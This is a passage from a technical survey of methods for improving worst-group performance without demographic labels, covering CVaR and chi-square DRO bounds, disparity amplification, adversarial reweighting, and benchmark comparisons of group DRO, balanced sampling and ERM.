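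### Ten people and a loose bound

The CVaR bound can be far above the average loss of any real group. Suppose two of ten people belong to a minority, and both have a loss of 3. Of the eight majority members, seven have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 9. The average loss is 3 for the minority and 2 for the majority, so the worst-group risk is 3. CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ is the average of the two largest losses, 9 and 3, which is 6.

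The 6 is the average loss of an actual pair of people, one from the majority and one from the minority. We wouldn't normally call these two a group, but the bound has to cover every possible pair.

The slack also misdirects training. In the worst-case distribution, the majority member with the loss of 9 has half of the weight and the two minority members share the other half. Taking one unit off the loss of 9 lowers CVaR by 0.5, but splitting that reduction equally between the two minority members lowers it by only 0.25. If training brings the 9 down to 3, CVaR halves and the minority is no better off. Group DRO, which uses the group labels, would have put all the weight on the minority.

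The bound is tight when losses differ between groups but hardly vary within them. If both minority members had a loss of 6 and everyone else a loss of 1, the CVaR and the minority's average would both be 6. A dialect that a speech recogniser almost never transcribes correctly may come close to this. Most large groups contain both easy and hard cases, and the tail then consists of the hard cases from all of them.

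The bound is weakest for error rates. As shown earlier, CVaR is then the overall error rate divided by $\alpha$, capped at 1. For a classifier with a 5% error rate, the bound for groups that make up at least a tenth of the population is 50%, which is the error rate of a group of exactly a tenth if every error falls in it. The only way to lower this bound is to lower the overall error rate, which is already the aim of ERM.

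*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) raises the general objection that an uncertainty set around the whole distribution includes changes in what people within a group are like and in how their outcomes arise, which are unrelated to the balance between groups. When these changes determine the worst case, the bound gives little information about any demographic group.

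### How a fair start turns unfair

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, applied the label-free argument to fairness. They call it "representation disparity" when a low average loss hides a high loss for a small group. Once the model is in use, people who get bad results stop using the service and supply no more data, so the next model fits their group even less well. Hashimoto and colleagues call this "disparity amplification".

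In their model, a service retrains in rounds on the data of its current users. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users and an average loss of $R_k$, the expected number in the next round is

$$\lambda_k^{\text{next}}=\nu(R_k)\,\lambda_k+b_k$$

where $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. With a constant loss, the group settles at $b_k/(1-\nu)$ users.

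Suppose that each of two groups gains 1,000 new users per round, and that the fraction of a group's users who stay each round equals the model's accuracy for that group. At 90% accuracy for both, each group settles at 10,000 users. If retraining gradually moves the model to 98% for one group and 50% for the other, the groups settle at 50,000 and 2,000. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 96% because the shrinking group counts for less and less in the average. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) point out this effect in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*. A company that monitors only the average would think the service was improving.

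ERM can set this off even when both groups start out equal. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, everyone in one group has the value −1, everyone in the other has the value 1, and the model is a single number $\theta$ judged by squared error. With equal groups, ERM chooses $\theta=0$ and everyone has a loss of 1. Let the fraction who stay be $e^{-R}$, and suppose that chance raises the second group's share to 51%:

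1. ERM moves $\theta$ to 0.02, the new average.
2. The second group's loss falls to 0.96 and the first group's rises to 1.04.
3. In the second group 38.3% of users stay, against 35.3% in the first.
4. After equal numbers of newcomers arrive, the second group's share is 51.1%.

Each round multiplies a small imbalance by $3/e\approx1.10$, so the fair solution is unstable. Eventually $\theta$ settles at the larger group's value. Members of the other group then have a loss of 4, and 98% of them leave after every round.

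ERM doesn't always amplify a disparity. If users left faster, at a rate given by $e^{-2R}$, newcomers would make up most of each round's data and the imbalance would shrink by about a third per round. Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general condition for instability that depends on how strongly the groups' losses respond to their shares and how strongly users respond to losses. Under the absolute error, ERM fits the median, which jumps to the larger group as soon as the shares differ, so no pattern of leaving makes the fair solution stable.

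### The chi-square ball and its radius

Hashimoto and colleagues replace the average with the worst case over a chi-square ball, which they found easy to optimise and better in practice than other divergences. The ball has to be large enough to contain every group's distribution. Write $w=P_g/P$ for the factor by which an example's probability changes. They observe that $w$ never differs from 1 by more than $1/\alpha-1$ (which is true for $\alpha\le1/2$, and so for the smaller of any two groups), and they set the radius to the square of this number:

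$$r=\Big(\frac1\alpha-1\Big)^2$$

At $\alpha=0.2$ that is 16. A much smaller ball is sufficient. Since $w$ is at most $1/\alpha$ and averages 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w-1)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[w^2]-1\le\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[w]-1=\frac1\alpha-1$$

which is 4 at $\alpha=0.2$. A radius of 16 is what a group with a share of 1/17 needs, so a trainer who asks for protection down to 20% gets it down to 6% and pays for the difference in average performance. The threshold formula in the paper is more cautious still. Its constant matches the halved version of the divergence, while the paper defines the divergence without the half, so at $\alpha=0.2$ the formula corresponds to a radius of 32.

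The calculation above applies to every distribution in CVaR's uncertainty set, not just to groups. CVaR's set therefore lies inside even the smaller ball, and CVaR is never the looser bound. For the ten people, the ceilings on worst-group risk at $\alpha=0.2$ are:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| True worst-group risk | 3 |
| CVaR | 6 |
| Chi-square ball, radius 4 | 7 |
| Chi-square ball, radius 16 | 9 |

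With ten people, a radius of 9 is enough to put all the probability on one of them. At radius 16 the objective is therefore the largest single loss, and training would use only the loss of one majority member.

The chi-square bound applies to one round. Hashimoto and colleagues extend it by induction. If a group's loss remains low enough, enough of its members stay to keep its share above $\alpha$, so the bound still covers the group in the next round. Suppose a group supplies 30% of newcomers, no group ever keeps more than 90% of its users, and $\alpha=0.2$. The group's share then stays above 20% as long as at least 85% of its members stay each round. But the bound may still be large after it is minimised, and even the best available model may lose more than 15% of them. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

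### A simulation and an autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of users. One straight boundary can classify both groups accurately, but the best boundary for either group alone is only 50% accurate on the other. Each group gained 1,000 new users per round, and users left in proportion to their group's error rate. The researchers trained a logistic regression in every round and repeated the experiment ten times. With ERM, the minority's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. With DRO at $\alpha=0.2$, it stayed at about 80%. In a separate test of unequal group sizes, DRO classified 75% of the minority correctly even when the minority made up only 1% of the data.

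In the second experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues tested autocomplete systems on people. The systems were simple models that predict each word from the one before, trained on 366,361 tweets that an earlier study had sorted by estimated dialect, African-American English or Standard American English. The researchers varied the African-American English share from 10% to 90% over five levels and trained one system with ERM and one with DRO at each level. They then paid 1,000 online workers to each retype ten tweets in a single dialect with the help of one of the ten systems. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use such a system.

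Hashimoto and colleagues put the survey answers into their retention model and simulated the rounds, without observing real users leave over time. In the simulation, DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slight declines for the majority. Workers' written comments suggested that they cared more about autocomplete for slang than for common words.

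The study is good evidence that the tail objective changed what the models could complete, but weaker evidence about minority users, because the workers were assigned a dialect to copy and may not have spoken it. According to the paper's appendix, the satisfaction score also came from asking workers how happy they were with the paid task as a whole, not with the suggestions.

Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people in the worst-case distribution may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. In the ten-person example, half the protection goes to a member of the majority. They also warn that noisy or malicious data points can look just like a neglected minority, which is the problem that led to the trimming methods described earlier. They leave the philosophical dispute over Rawls's principle open.

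### Counting only the errors that follow a pattern

Lahoti and colleagues reply that a tail objective protects too many groups. Membership in a real group usually correlates with other data, as when ethnicity correlates with postcode, whereas mislabelled examples and outliers are scattered. They therefore count a set of people as a group only if a simple function of the features and the outcome can identify its members.

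Their method, adversarially reweighted learning, trains two models against each other. The learner makes the predictions. The adversary takes an example's features and true outcome, but not its loss, and returns a score $f$ between 0 and 1. The example's weight in training is

$$1+\frac{n\,f(x,y)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i,y_i)}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. The adversary adjusts its scores to raise the weighted loss, and the learner adjusts its predictions to lower it. Every example keeps a weight of at least 1, so nobody drops out of training. Lahoti and colleagues used a small neural network as the learner and found that a linear adversary worked best on their small datasets.

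Suppose the two minority members among the ten people live in the same district, and the outlier, the person with the loss of 9, resembles the other majority members. The adversary can raise the minority's weight by giving their district a high score, but raising the outlier's weight would also raise the weights of the people who resemble him, whose losses are low.

The comparison used Adult, COMPAS and LSAC, a dataset on law students. Lahoti and colleagues removed sex and race before training and used them only to score the results. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. They tuned one version of DRO as Hashimoto and colleagues recommend and another for the best overall AUC.

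| Dataset | Measure | ERM | DRO | DRO, tuned for AUC | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Overall | 0.898 | 0.874 | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| Adult | Worst group | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | Overall | 0.813 | 0.662 | 0.709 | 0.823 |
| LSAC | Worst group | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | Overall | 0.748 | 0.619 | 0.699 | 0.743 |
| COMPAS | Worst group | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

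Adversarial reweighting beat DRO on every dataset, but it improved on ERM by about one point on Adult and LSAC, and on COMPAS the worst group did 1.6 points worse than under ERM. To explain the COMPAS result, Lahoti and colleagues tested how well a linear model could predict a person's race from the other data. It was right 90% of the time on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. These accuracies overstate how well the other data predict race when one group dominates, since always guessing the largest group would be right about 85% of the time on Adult.

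A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, found the COMPAS result worrying because criminal justice records are known to carry racial bias, and a method that can't find the groups there may miss them in other important applications. Another reviewer observed that nothing guarantees that the adversary finds coherent regions instead of outliers, except that a linear function is too simple to single out outliers.

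Wrong labels hurt both approaches. Lahoti and colleagues flipped a random share of the labels on Adult and ran DRO at $\alpha=0.2$. The two methods performed almost equally until about 20% of the labels were wrong, which is enough to fill the tail with wrong labels alone. Beyond that point, DRO did much worse.

### Choosing α from the smallest group

The bound suggests a rule for $\alpha$ that the earlier motives lacked, which is to set it to the share of the smallest group that deserves protection. The share is easier to learn than anyone's membership. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, suggest a survey in which each person tosses a coin. On tails the person answers truthfully, and on heads a second toss decides the answer. If a fraction $\beta$ of people answer "yes", then

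$$\beta=\tfrac14(1-\alpha)+\tfrac34\alpha,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=2\beta-\tfrac12$$

No single answer reveals whether the respondent belongs to the group, but the group's share of the population can still be estimated. This privacy makes the estimate less precise. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, the standard error is nearly three percentage points with 1,000 respondents, and getting it below one point takes about 8,000.

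They then trained at the true share of the smallest group on four datasets. The table gives the lowest accuracy of any group, in percent.

| Method | Adult, α = 4.8% | Law School, α = 2.7% | COMPAS, α = 9.5% | CelebA, α = 7.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square DRO | 69.7 | 56.1 | 47.7 | 45.9 |
| CVaR | 69.9 | 57.1 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| Blind Pareto Fairness | 76.9 | 75.9 | 56.4 | 90.3 |
| Gradient reweighting | 79.8 | 77.4 | 64.6 | 91.1 |
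| Trained with group labels | 81.2 | 78.7 | 63.9 | 91.6 |

CVaR and chi-square DRO performed poorly for the groups the rule was meant to protect. On COMPAS, their overall accuracies were 53% and 55%, not much better than random guessing.

*Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* (Martinez, Bertran and colleagues, 2021) proves a result that explains why. Suppose that an outcome is yes or no and that even the best possible model is wrong 10% of the time, because the features do not fully determine the outcome. An adversary can pair each case where the less likely outcome occurred with a case that has the same features and the more likely outcome. The paired cases make up 20% of the data, and yes and no are equally common among them whatever the features are, so no forecast has a lower average log-loss on them than 50%. At $\alpha=0.2$ or less, the forecast with the lowest CVaR of the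 log-loss is therefore 50% for everyone.

In general, the critical size is the number of classes times the average probability of the least likely class. The best models in the table were wrong about a third of the time on COMPAS. If most of those errors are unavoidable, the critical size there is around two thirds, far above the tail fraction of 9.5%. On Adult, where the error rate is about 15%, the critical size could be as high as 30%, while the smallest group is 4.8%. When a model forecasts close to 50% for everybody, small errors in training can tip its predictions either way, which probably accounts for much of the lost accuracy.

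A developer may have to choose between an $\alpha$ small enough to cover the minority and one large enough to produce a useful classifier. *Just Train Twice* (2021) tunes $\alpha$ instead of setting it by the minority's size. Setting it by size can also target the wrong group, since on Adult the smallest group did not have the lowest accuracy.

The two better label-free methods in the table use the tail differently. Martinez and colleagues object that CVaR ignores everyone below the threshold. Among the ten people, the seven losses of 1 could all rise to 2 without changing the CVaR. Blind Pareto Fairness gives every example some minimum weight to avoid harming the rest of the population needlessly. *Alpha and Prejudice* proposes gradient reweighting, which gives an example weight only if a training step on it would also lower the average loss of the tail. An outlier whose gradient points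 away from those of the other hard cases gets no weight, while an easy case gets some if training on it helps with the hard ones.

Both still solve a problem defined by $\alpha$, so the critical size applies in principle to Blind Pareto Fairness too. Martinez and colleagues make the same point about adversarial reweighting, where a sufficiently flexible adversary with no minimum group size would also drive the learner to the 50% forecast.

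### What a few labels can do

Many datasets have group labels for only some people, because others decline to state their group. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, minimise the worst-group risk under the worst assignment of the missing labels. An assignment is allowed only if it agrees with every known label and gives each group roughly its known share of the data. If the true assignment is allowed, the objective is an upper bound on the true worst-group risk, and extra labels can tighten this bound but never loosen it.

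If we know only that the minority has two of the ten people, the bound is 6. Suppose the person with the loss of 9 now says he belongs to the majority. The minority's average loss is then at most 3, since the two highest remaining losses are both 3, and the majority's is at most 2.5. This one label lowers the bound to 3, the true value, because it rules out counting him in the minority.

The group shares can be estimated from the people who did answer. With 1,000 of them, the chance that a group's estimated share is off by more than five percentage points is at most about 1.3%. This assumes that people withhold their group at random. People who expect discrimination have a reason not to answer, and if they don't, the estimate is too low for the group at risk. Lokhande and colleagues allow for such errors by widening the permitted range of shares, which loosens the bound again.

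### Lifting the worst group without closing the gap

Improving the worst group's result doesn't necessarily make groups more equal. If accuracy rises from 70% to 75% for one group and from 80% to 90% for another, the gap grows from 10 points to 15. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for missing or partial group data and reports experiments in which improving the worst case did not improve parity between groups. It also cites studies in which improving the worst case did improve measures such as equalised odds. A tail objective may therefore not satisfy a legal standard of equal rates.

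Closing a gap between groups can also make a model worse for the worst-off group. Lahoti and colleagues compared their method, adversarial reweighting, with one that uses group labels to close the gap in false positive rates. The second method shrank the gap between the sexes to between 0.02 and 0.05, but on Adult it gave the worst group an AUC of 0.835, lower than under ERM, and reduced overall AUC by five points. On LSAC it did slightly better for the worst group than adversarial reweighting, with an AUC of 0.805 against 0.798.

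According to the survey, the main weakness of methods that target the worst losses is their sensitivity to outliers. In classification, the "least advantaged group" may consist mostly of misclassified cases with nothing else in common. SURE, a 2023 method covered in the survey, addresses this by giving a region of the data more weight only when its error rate is significantly high in a statistical test, so that random mistakes don't attract weight. Other methods guess people's groups from correlated features, but the guesses may be wrong and may themselves invade privacy. Trusted third parties can hold the group data instead, but this costs money and raises problems of security and public trust.

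Most tests of these methods take complete datasets and delete the group column, so they do not reproduce how people actually withhold information. They also use the deleted column to score the results. A lender or speech service that never had the column can compute its CVaR but, as Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge, will have difficulty telling whether the method worked for the people it was meant to help.

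## Do tail objectives beat the plain average in practice?

On public datasets with group labels, tail objectives have often failed to help the worst-off group. One reason is that a large network can bring the loss on every training example close to zero, which minimises the mean, CVaR at every tail fraction and the worst-group risk. Replacing the average then changes the result only if training stops before that point, or if the new objective leads to a different zero-loss model.

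### Group DRO on networks that memorise

Sagawa and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested group DRO on two pretrained networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text. Each of their three datasets contains a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in most examples but not in all:

- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, and the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land.
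- In CelebA, where the model must recognise blond hair, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never". Only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs have such a word in a second sentence that follows from the first.

Each combination of label and shortcut forms a group. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

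| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

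With standard training, average-loss training and group DRO both reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group, and on CelebA and MultiNLI they had similarly poor test accuracy on the worst group. Waterbirds was a partial exception, where group DRO did 17 points better on the worst group even though both models classified every training image correctly. Perfect accuracy still leaves small differences in loss, which may explain the gain.

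The large gains came from regularisation. Sagawa and colleagues either stopped training early or raised the penalty on large weights to 1,000 or 10,000 times its usual strength. The model could no longer fit every training example, so the objective determined which ones it got wrong. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM got 35.7% of the worst group's training examples right, and group DRO got 97.5%.

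ERM did better without strong regularisation, so comparing the methods under strong regularisation overstates the advantage of group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods with each at its best setting from one shared grid. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for ERM with balanced sampling, which draws every group equally often, and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, ERM reached 47.8%, balanced sampling 83.3% and group DRO 88.9%. Most of the gain over ERM on these two image datasets therefore came from balancing the groups. On MultiNLI, balanced sampling did slightly worse than ERM, with 64.8% against 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

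### When the weights stop mattering

Many different models can have zero training loss, and the objective might affect which one training finds. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, in some settings, a tail objective does not lead to a better model than the plain average. They consider every method that lowers a weighted average of the training losses at each step, whether the weights stay fixed, as in balanced sampling, or change during training, as in group DRO and CVaR.

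For a linear model with parameters $\theta$ and squared loss, one step of such a method is

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\eta\sum_i q_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its target, $q_i$ its weight and $\eta$ the step size. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to $\theta$. The weights determine how much of each input it adds, but they can't move $\theta$ in any other direction. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one set of multiples fits every example. Every weighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore ends at the same model, provided that training starts from the same point.

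Suppose there are two examples with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and targets 3 and 0, and training starts at $\theta=(0,0,0)$. The only combination of the inputs that fits both targets is twice the first minus the second, so training ends at $\theta=(2,-1,1)$, even if the first example counts a hundred times as much as the second. But with such unequal weights, the model fits the first example early, when $\theta$ is about (1.5, 0, 1.5) and the prediction for the second example is still 1.5 instead of 0, so stopping at that point gives a different model.

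The result for linear models also applies to CVaR, even though CVaR gives most examples no weight at any one step. CVaR is never below the mean, so if CVaR reaches zero, the mean training loss does too.

Zhai and colleagues extend the theorem to very wide, fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models around their starting point. If the example weights settle at positive values, the outputs of the reweighted network and the ERM network differ by at most order $d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the width of the layers. Regularisation makes a difference only if it is strong, because the gap is at most of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ when the average training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$. In a test of the linear case on six handwritten digits, ERM, balanced weights and group DRO ended at the same parameters. A mild penalty left the three together, but one a hundred times as strong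 separated them.

Log-loss never reaches a minimum, because a classifier can always lower it by becoming more confident. A linear classifier's boundary still settles on the one farthest from the nearest examples, and that boundary is the same for any positive weights on the examples.

The theorem doesn't apply when training ends early, when the penalty is strong, or when the model cannot fit the data. It also doesn't cover networks of ordinary width, such as ResNet50 and BERT, whose features change a great deal during training. For them, it is only a plausible explanation of what Sagawa and colleagues saw. It doesn't cover discarding examples either, because the model then has fewer points to fit. It does suggest that more data or better pretraining can help even when reweighting the examples cannot, because the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point.

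### The comparisons of 2021

Three studies from 2021 compared tail objectives with simpler methods. They used old networks, so their accuracies are outdated, but their designs still show what drives the results.

*Just Train Twice* compared ERM, CVaR and group DRO with its own method, which trains a model briefly with ERM, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data in which those examples appear many times. The researchers tuned every method by worst-group accuracy on a small labelled validation set. Only group DRO used group labels in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

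| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. CVaR closed about 21% by the same calculation. As in the DORO tests described earlier, CVaR made a large gain only on CelebA, where average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.5%.

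CVaR did poorly because few of the examples in its tail came from the worst group. On Waterbirds, that group made up between 1% and 10% of the tail over the course of training, compared with 19% of the fixed list of examples that Just Train Twice repeated. The tail also changed from step to step, and at some points it included only a fifth of the group's examples, whereas the fixed list always included nearly nine tenths. When the researchers updated the list every 10 or 20 epochs (passes through the data), worst-group accuracy fell to 77% and 72%, respectively.

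In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested whether these methods are needed. They ran each method on the same four datasets with 50 random combinations of settings, five times per combination. They balanced the groups in two ways, by balanced sampling and by randomly discarding examples until every group was the size of the smallest. Averaged over the datasets, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ERM, 74.1% for Just Train Twice, 78.4% for balanced sampling, 78.8% for discarding and 80.5% for group DRO.

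Group DRO's lead came entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averaged 81.3%, while discarding data averaged 82.2%. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too blunt for MultiNLI, where the shortcut helps with only a small part of the data. Discarding took 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for group DRO, because so little data remained. On Waterbirds, it left 56 images in each of four groups, or 224 in total, under 5% of the training set. If a network can do well on a benchmark with so few images, its results there may be a poor guide to harder problems.

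Discarding data also hardly needed regularisation. Without it, the average fell by 1.5 points for discarding and by 10.3 for group DRO. One would expect this difference if weights matter little once a model fits all the training data.

Setting these results beside the shared-grid results of Sagawa and colleagues shows how much depends on the baseline:

| Dataset | ERM, 2019 | ERM, 2021 | Balanced sampling, 2019 | Balanced sampling, 2021 | Group DRO, 2019 | Group DRO, 2021 |
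|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 85.5 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 91.4 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 88.9 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 67.6 | 64.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 78.0 |

ERM's score rose by 22 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA between the studies, while the scores of group DRO and balanced sampling changed by less than five points. Group DRO's advantage over ERM on CelebA therefore shrank from 41 points to 7. Idrissi and colleagues searched over more kinds of settings, including the learning rate and batch size, which probably explains most of ERM's gain.

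*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used hospital records, which have no built-in shortcut. One database covered 212,140 inpatients, and two others covered 21,139 and 30,680 intensive care patients. The models predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, or readmission within 30 days. Groups were defined by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. The study compared ordinary ERM with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, model selection by worst-group performance, and five versions of group DRO.

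With few exceptions, no method beat ordinary ERM, whether performance was measured overall, on the worst group or on any single group. Balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients in one task, bringing predicted risks closer to actual rates. Group DRO over age groups made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients.

Differences in death rates help explain that failure. In the largest database, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, against 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. Predicting only the group's death rate for every patient would give a log-loss of about 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger. Plain group DRO therefore tends to concentrate on the older group, as it does on the harder-to-predict groups discussed earlier. Pfohl and colleagues also tried subtracting this baseline loss from each group's loss. That version reduced performance the least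 but still didn't beat ERM. They conclude that helping a group of patients further may take more data or less noisy prediction problems.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent results on the same image and text benchmarks come from better use of ordinary features. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, To, Wilson and colleagues (2025) train a network with ERM, freeze everything except its last layer, and replace that layer with 15 small classifiers, trained one after another on class-balanced samples of validation data. Each classifier learns one point per class, called a prototype, and favours the class whose prototype is nearest. A penalty pushes the prototypes of a class apart so that they rely on different features.

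To and colleagues compared the method with reproduced results from SubpopBench, a 2023 benchmark, on nine datasets with three seeds. They also trained a second version of ERM longer, with more varied image crops. The table gives worst-group accuracy without group labels, in percent. ImageNetBG tests object recognition against changed backgrounds, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM, longer training | Prototypes on ERM | Prototypes on longer ERM |
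|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 77.9 | 91.0 | 94.1 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 66.5 | 81.9 | 84.6 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 66.5 | 69.3 | 70.9 |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 86.4 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 75.6 | not reported | 76.8 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the prototypes added at least 16 points to either version of ERM. On CheXpert, longer training alone added 34 points, and the prototypes added one more. ERM did not train on the validation data that the prototypes used, so part of the gain may come from extra examples. To and colleagues also describe choosing settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which would require group labels, so it is unclear how much these results depend on those labels.

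When the validation data included group labels, the method scored 94.1% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, compared with published scores of 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. Group DRO scored higher on MultiNLI, with 77.7% compared with 75.3%.

These experiments still use ResNet50 and BERT. Evidence on newer pretrained models points both ways. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, combined the predictions of eight open language models, which range in size from about 4 to 24 billion parameters. Training adjusts only the eight mixing weights, so it cannot drive the loss to zero and the collapse cannot happen. Their objective uses robust satisficing, the alternative to DRO mentioned earlier. Given a target loss $\tau$, it looks for the smallest $\kappa$ such that, for every mix $q$ of the classes,

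$$\mathbb{E}_q[L]\le\tau+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $p$ is the original mix. By the dual form given earlier, this $\kappa$ is the value at which the entropic risk of the class losses, with $t=1/\kappa$, equals $\tau$. Minimising $\kappa$ therefore means finding the ensemble that tolerates the most risk aversion before it misses its target.

| Test | ERM | Group DRO | Target-based objective |
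|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.7 |
| News headlines, worst year | 76.8 | 75.6 | 77.2 |
| Film reviews, hardest class only | 28.3 | 32.5 | 36.3 |
| Question types, hardest class only | 67.1 | 69.9 | 72.0 |

Cetinkaya and colleagues designed the last two tests to be extreme, with every test case in the class that the models find hardest. The target-based objective beat ERM by five to eight points on those tests, and by 2.9 and 0.4 points on the natural shifts. Group DRO did worse than ERM on the headlines.

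The effects are much larger for tabular foundation models, which learn in advance how to make predictions from tables. Such a model predicts a new row's label by attending to the most relevant labelled rows. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) adapts one of them, TabPFN-3, without true group labels. The method sorts each class into clusters of similar rows, treats the clusters as groups and applies group DRO. It changes only the 8,320 parameters, about 0.016% of the model, that control how a new row attends to the labelled ones.

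Kim and colleagues' method raised average worst-group accuracy across five benchmarks from 47.9% to 72.6%. Training the same parameters with ERM gave 47.3%, which makes this an unusually clean comparison of the two objectives. When they fine-tuned the whole model, group DRO still beat ERM by 21 points. The method also raised average worst-group accuracy for four other tabular models by 15 to 22 points.

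Part of this gain may come from balancing the classes. In a yes-or-no task, a worst-group accuracy below 50% usually means the model tends to miss the rarer answer. Because each cluster lies within one class, reweighting the clusters also reweights the classes. The reported "mean" accuracy, which rose from 73.8% to 79.3%, weights all groups equally, so it doesn't show what happened to accuracy on the natural mix of cases. On census data from Massachusetts, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 77% to 71%.

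### The objective, model selection and features

A reported improvement in worst-group accuracy can come from the objective, from using group labels to choose the final model, or from better features. Each comparison below changes mainly one of these. Positive numbers mean higher worst-group accuracy, in percentage points.

| What changed | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | ERM to group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues | +28 Waterbirds, +41 CelebA, +11 MultiNLI |
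| Objective | ERM to group DRO, Idrissi and colleagues | +2 Waterbirds, +7 CelebA, +10 MultiNLI |
| Objective | Balanced sampling to group DRO, Idrissi and colleagues | −1 Waterbirds, +3 CelebA, +8 MultiNLI |
| Objective | ERM to group DRO on estimated groups, Kim and colleagues | +25 on average |
| Objective | ERM to group DRO, fixed language models, Cetinkaya and colleagues | +1 CivilComments, −1 news headlines |
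| Selection | CVaR, tuned by average instead of worst group, *Just Train Twice* | −14 Waterbirds, −28 CelebA |
| Selection | Group DRO, tuned by average instead of worst group, Idrissi and colleagues | −15 on average |
| Features | ERM to longer ERM, To and colleagues | +9 Waterbirds, +9 CelebA, +34 CheXpert |

In the study by Idrissi and colleagues, using group labels to select models improved worst-group accuracy more than changing the objective did. Group DRO beat ERM by 7 points on average, while selecting by average accuracy instead lowered both methods by about 15. Just Train Twice lost nearly 20 points and fell below ERM. In the Just Train Twice paper, CVaR tuned by average accuracy scored 36.1% on CelebA's worst group, 11 points below ERM tuned by worst-group accuracy. Comparing a tail method selected with group labels to an ERM model selected by average accuracy therefore attributes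 gains from the labels to the objective.

A small number of those labels can be enough. Just Train Twice kept its full accuracy on Waterbirds with a tenth of the original validation set, about 119 examples, but lost 11 points with a twentieth of it.

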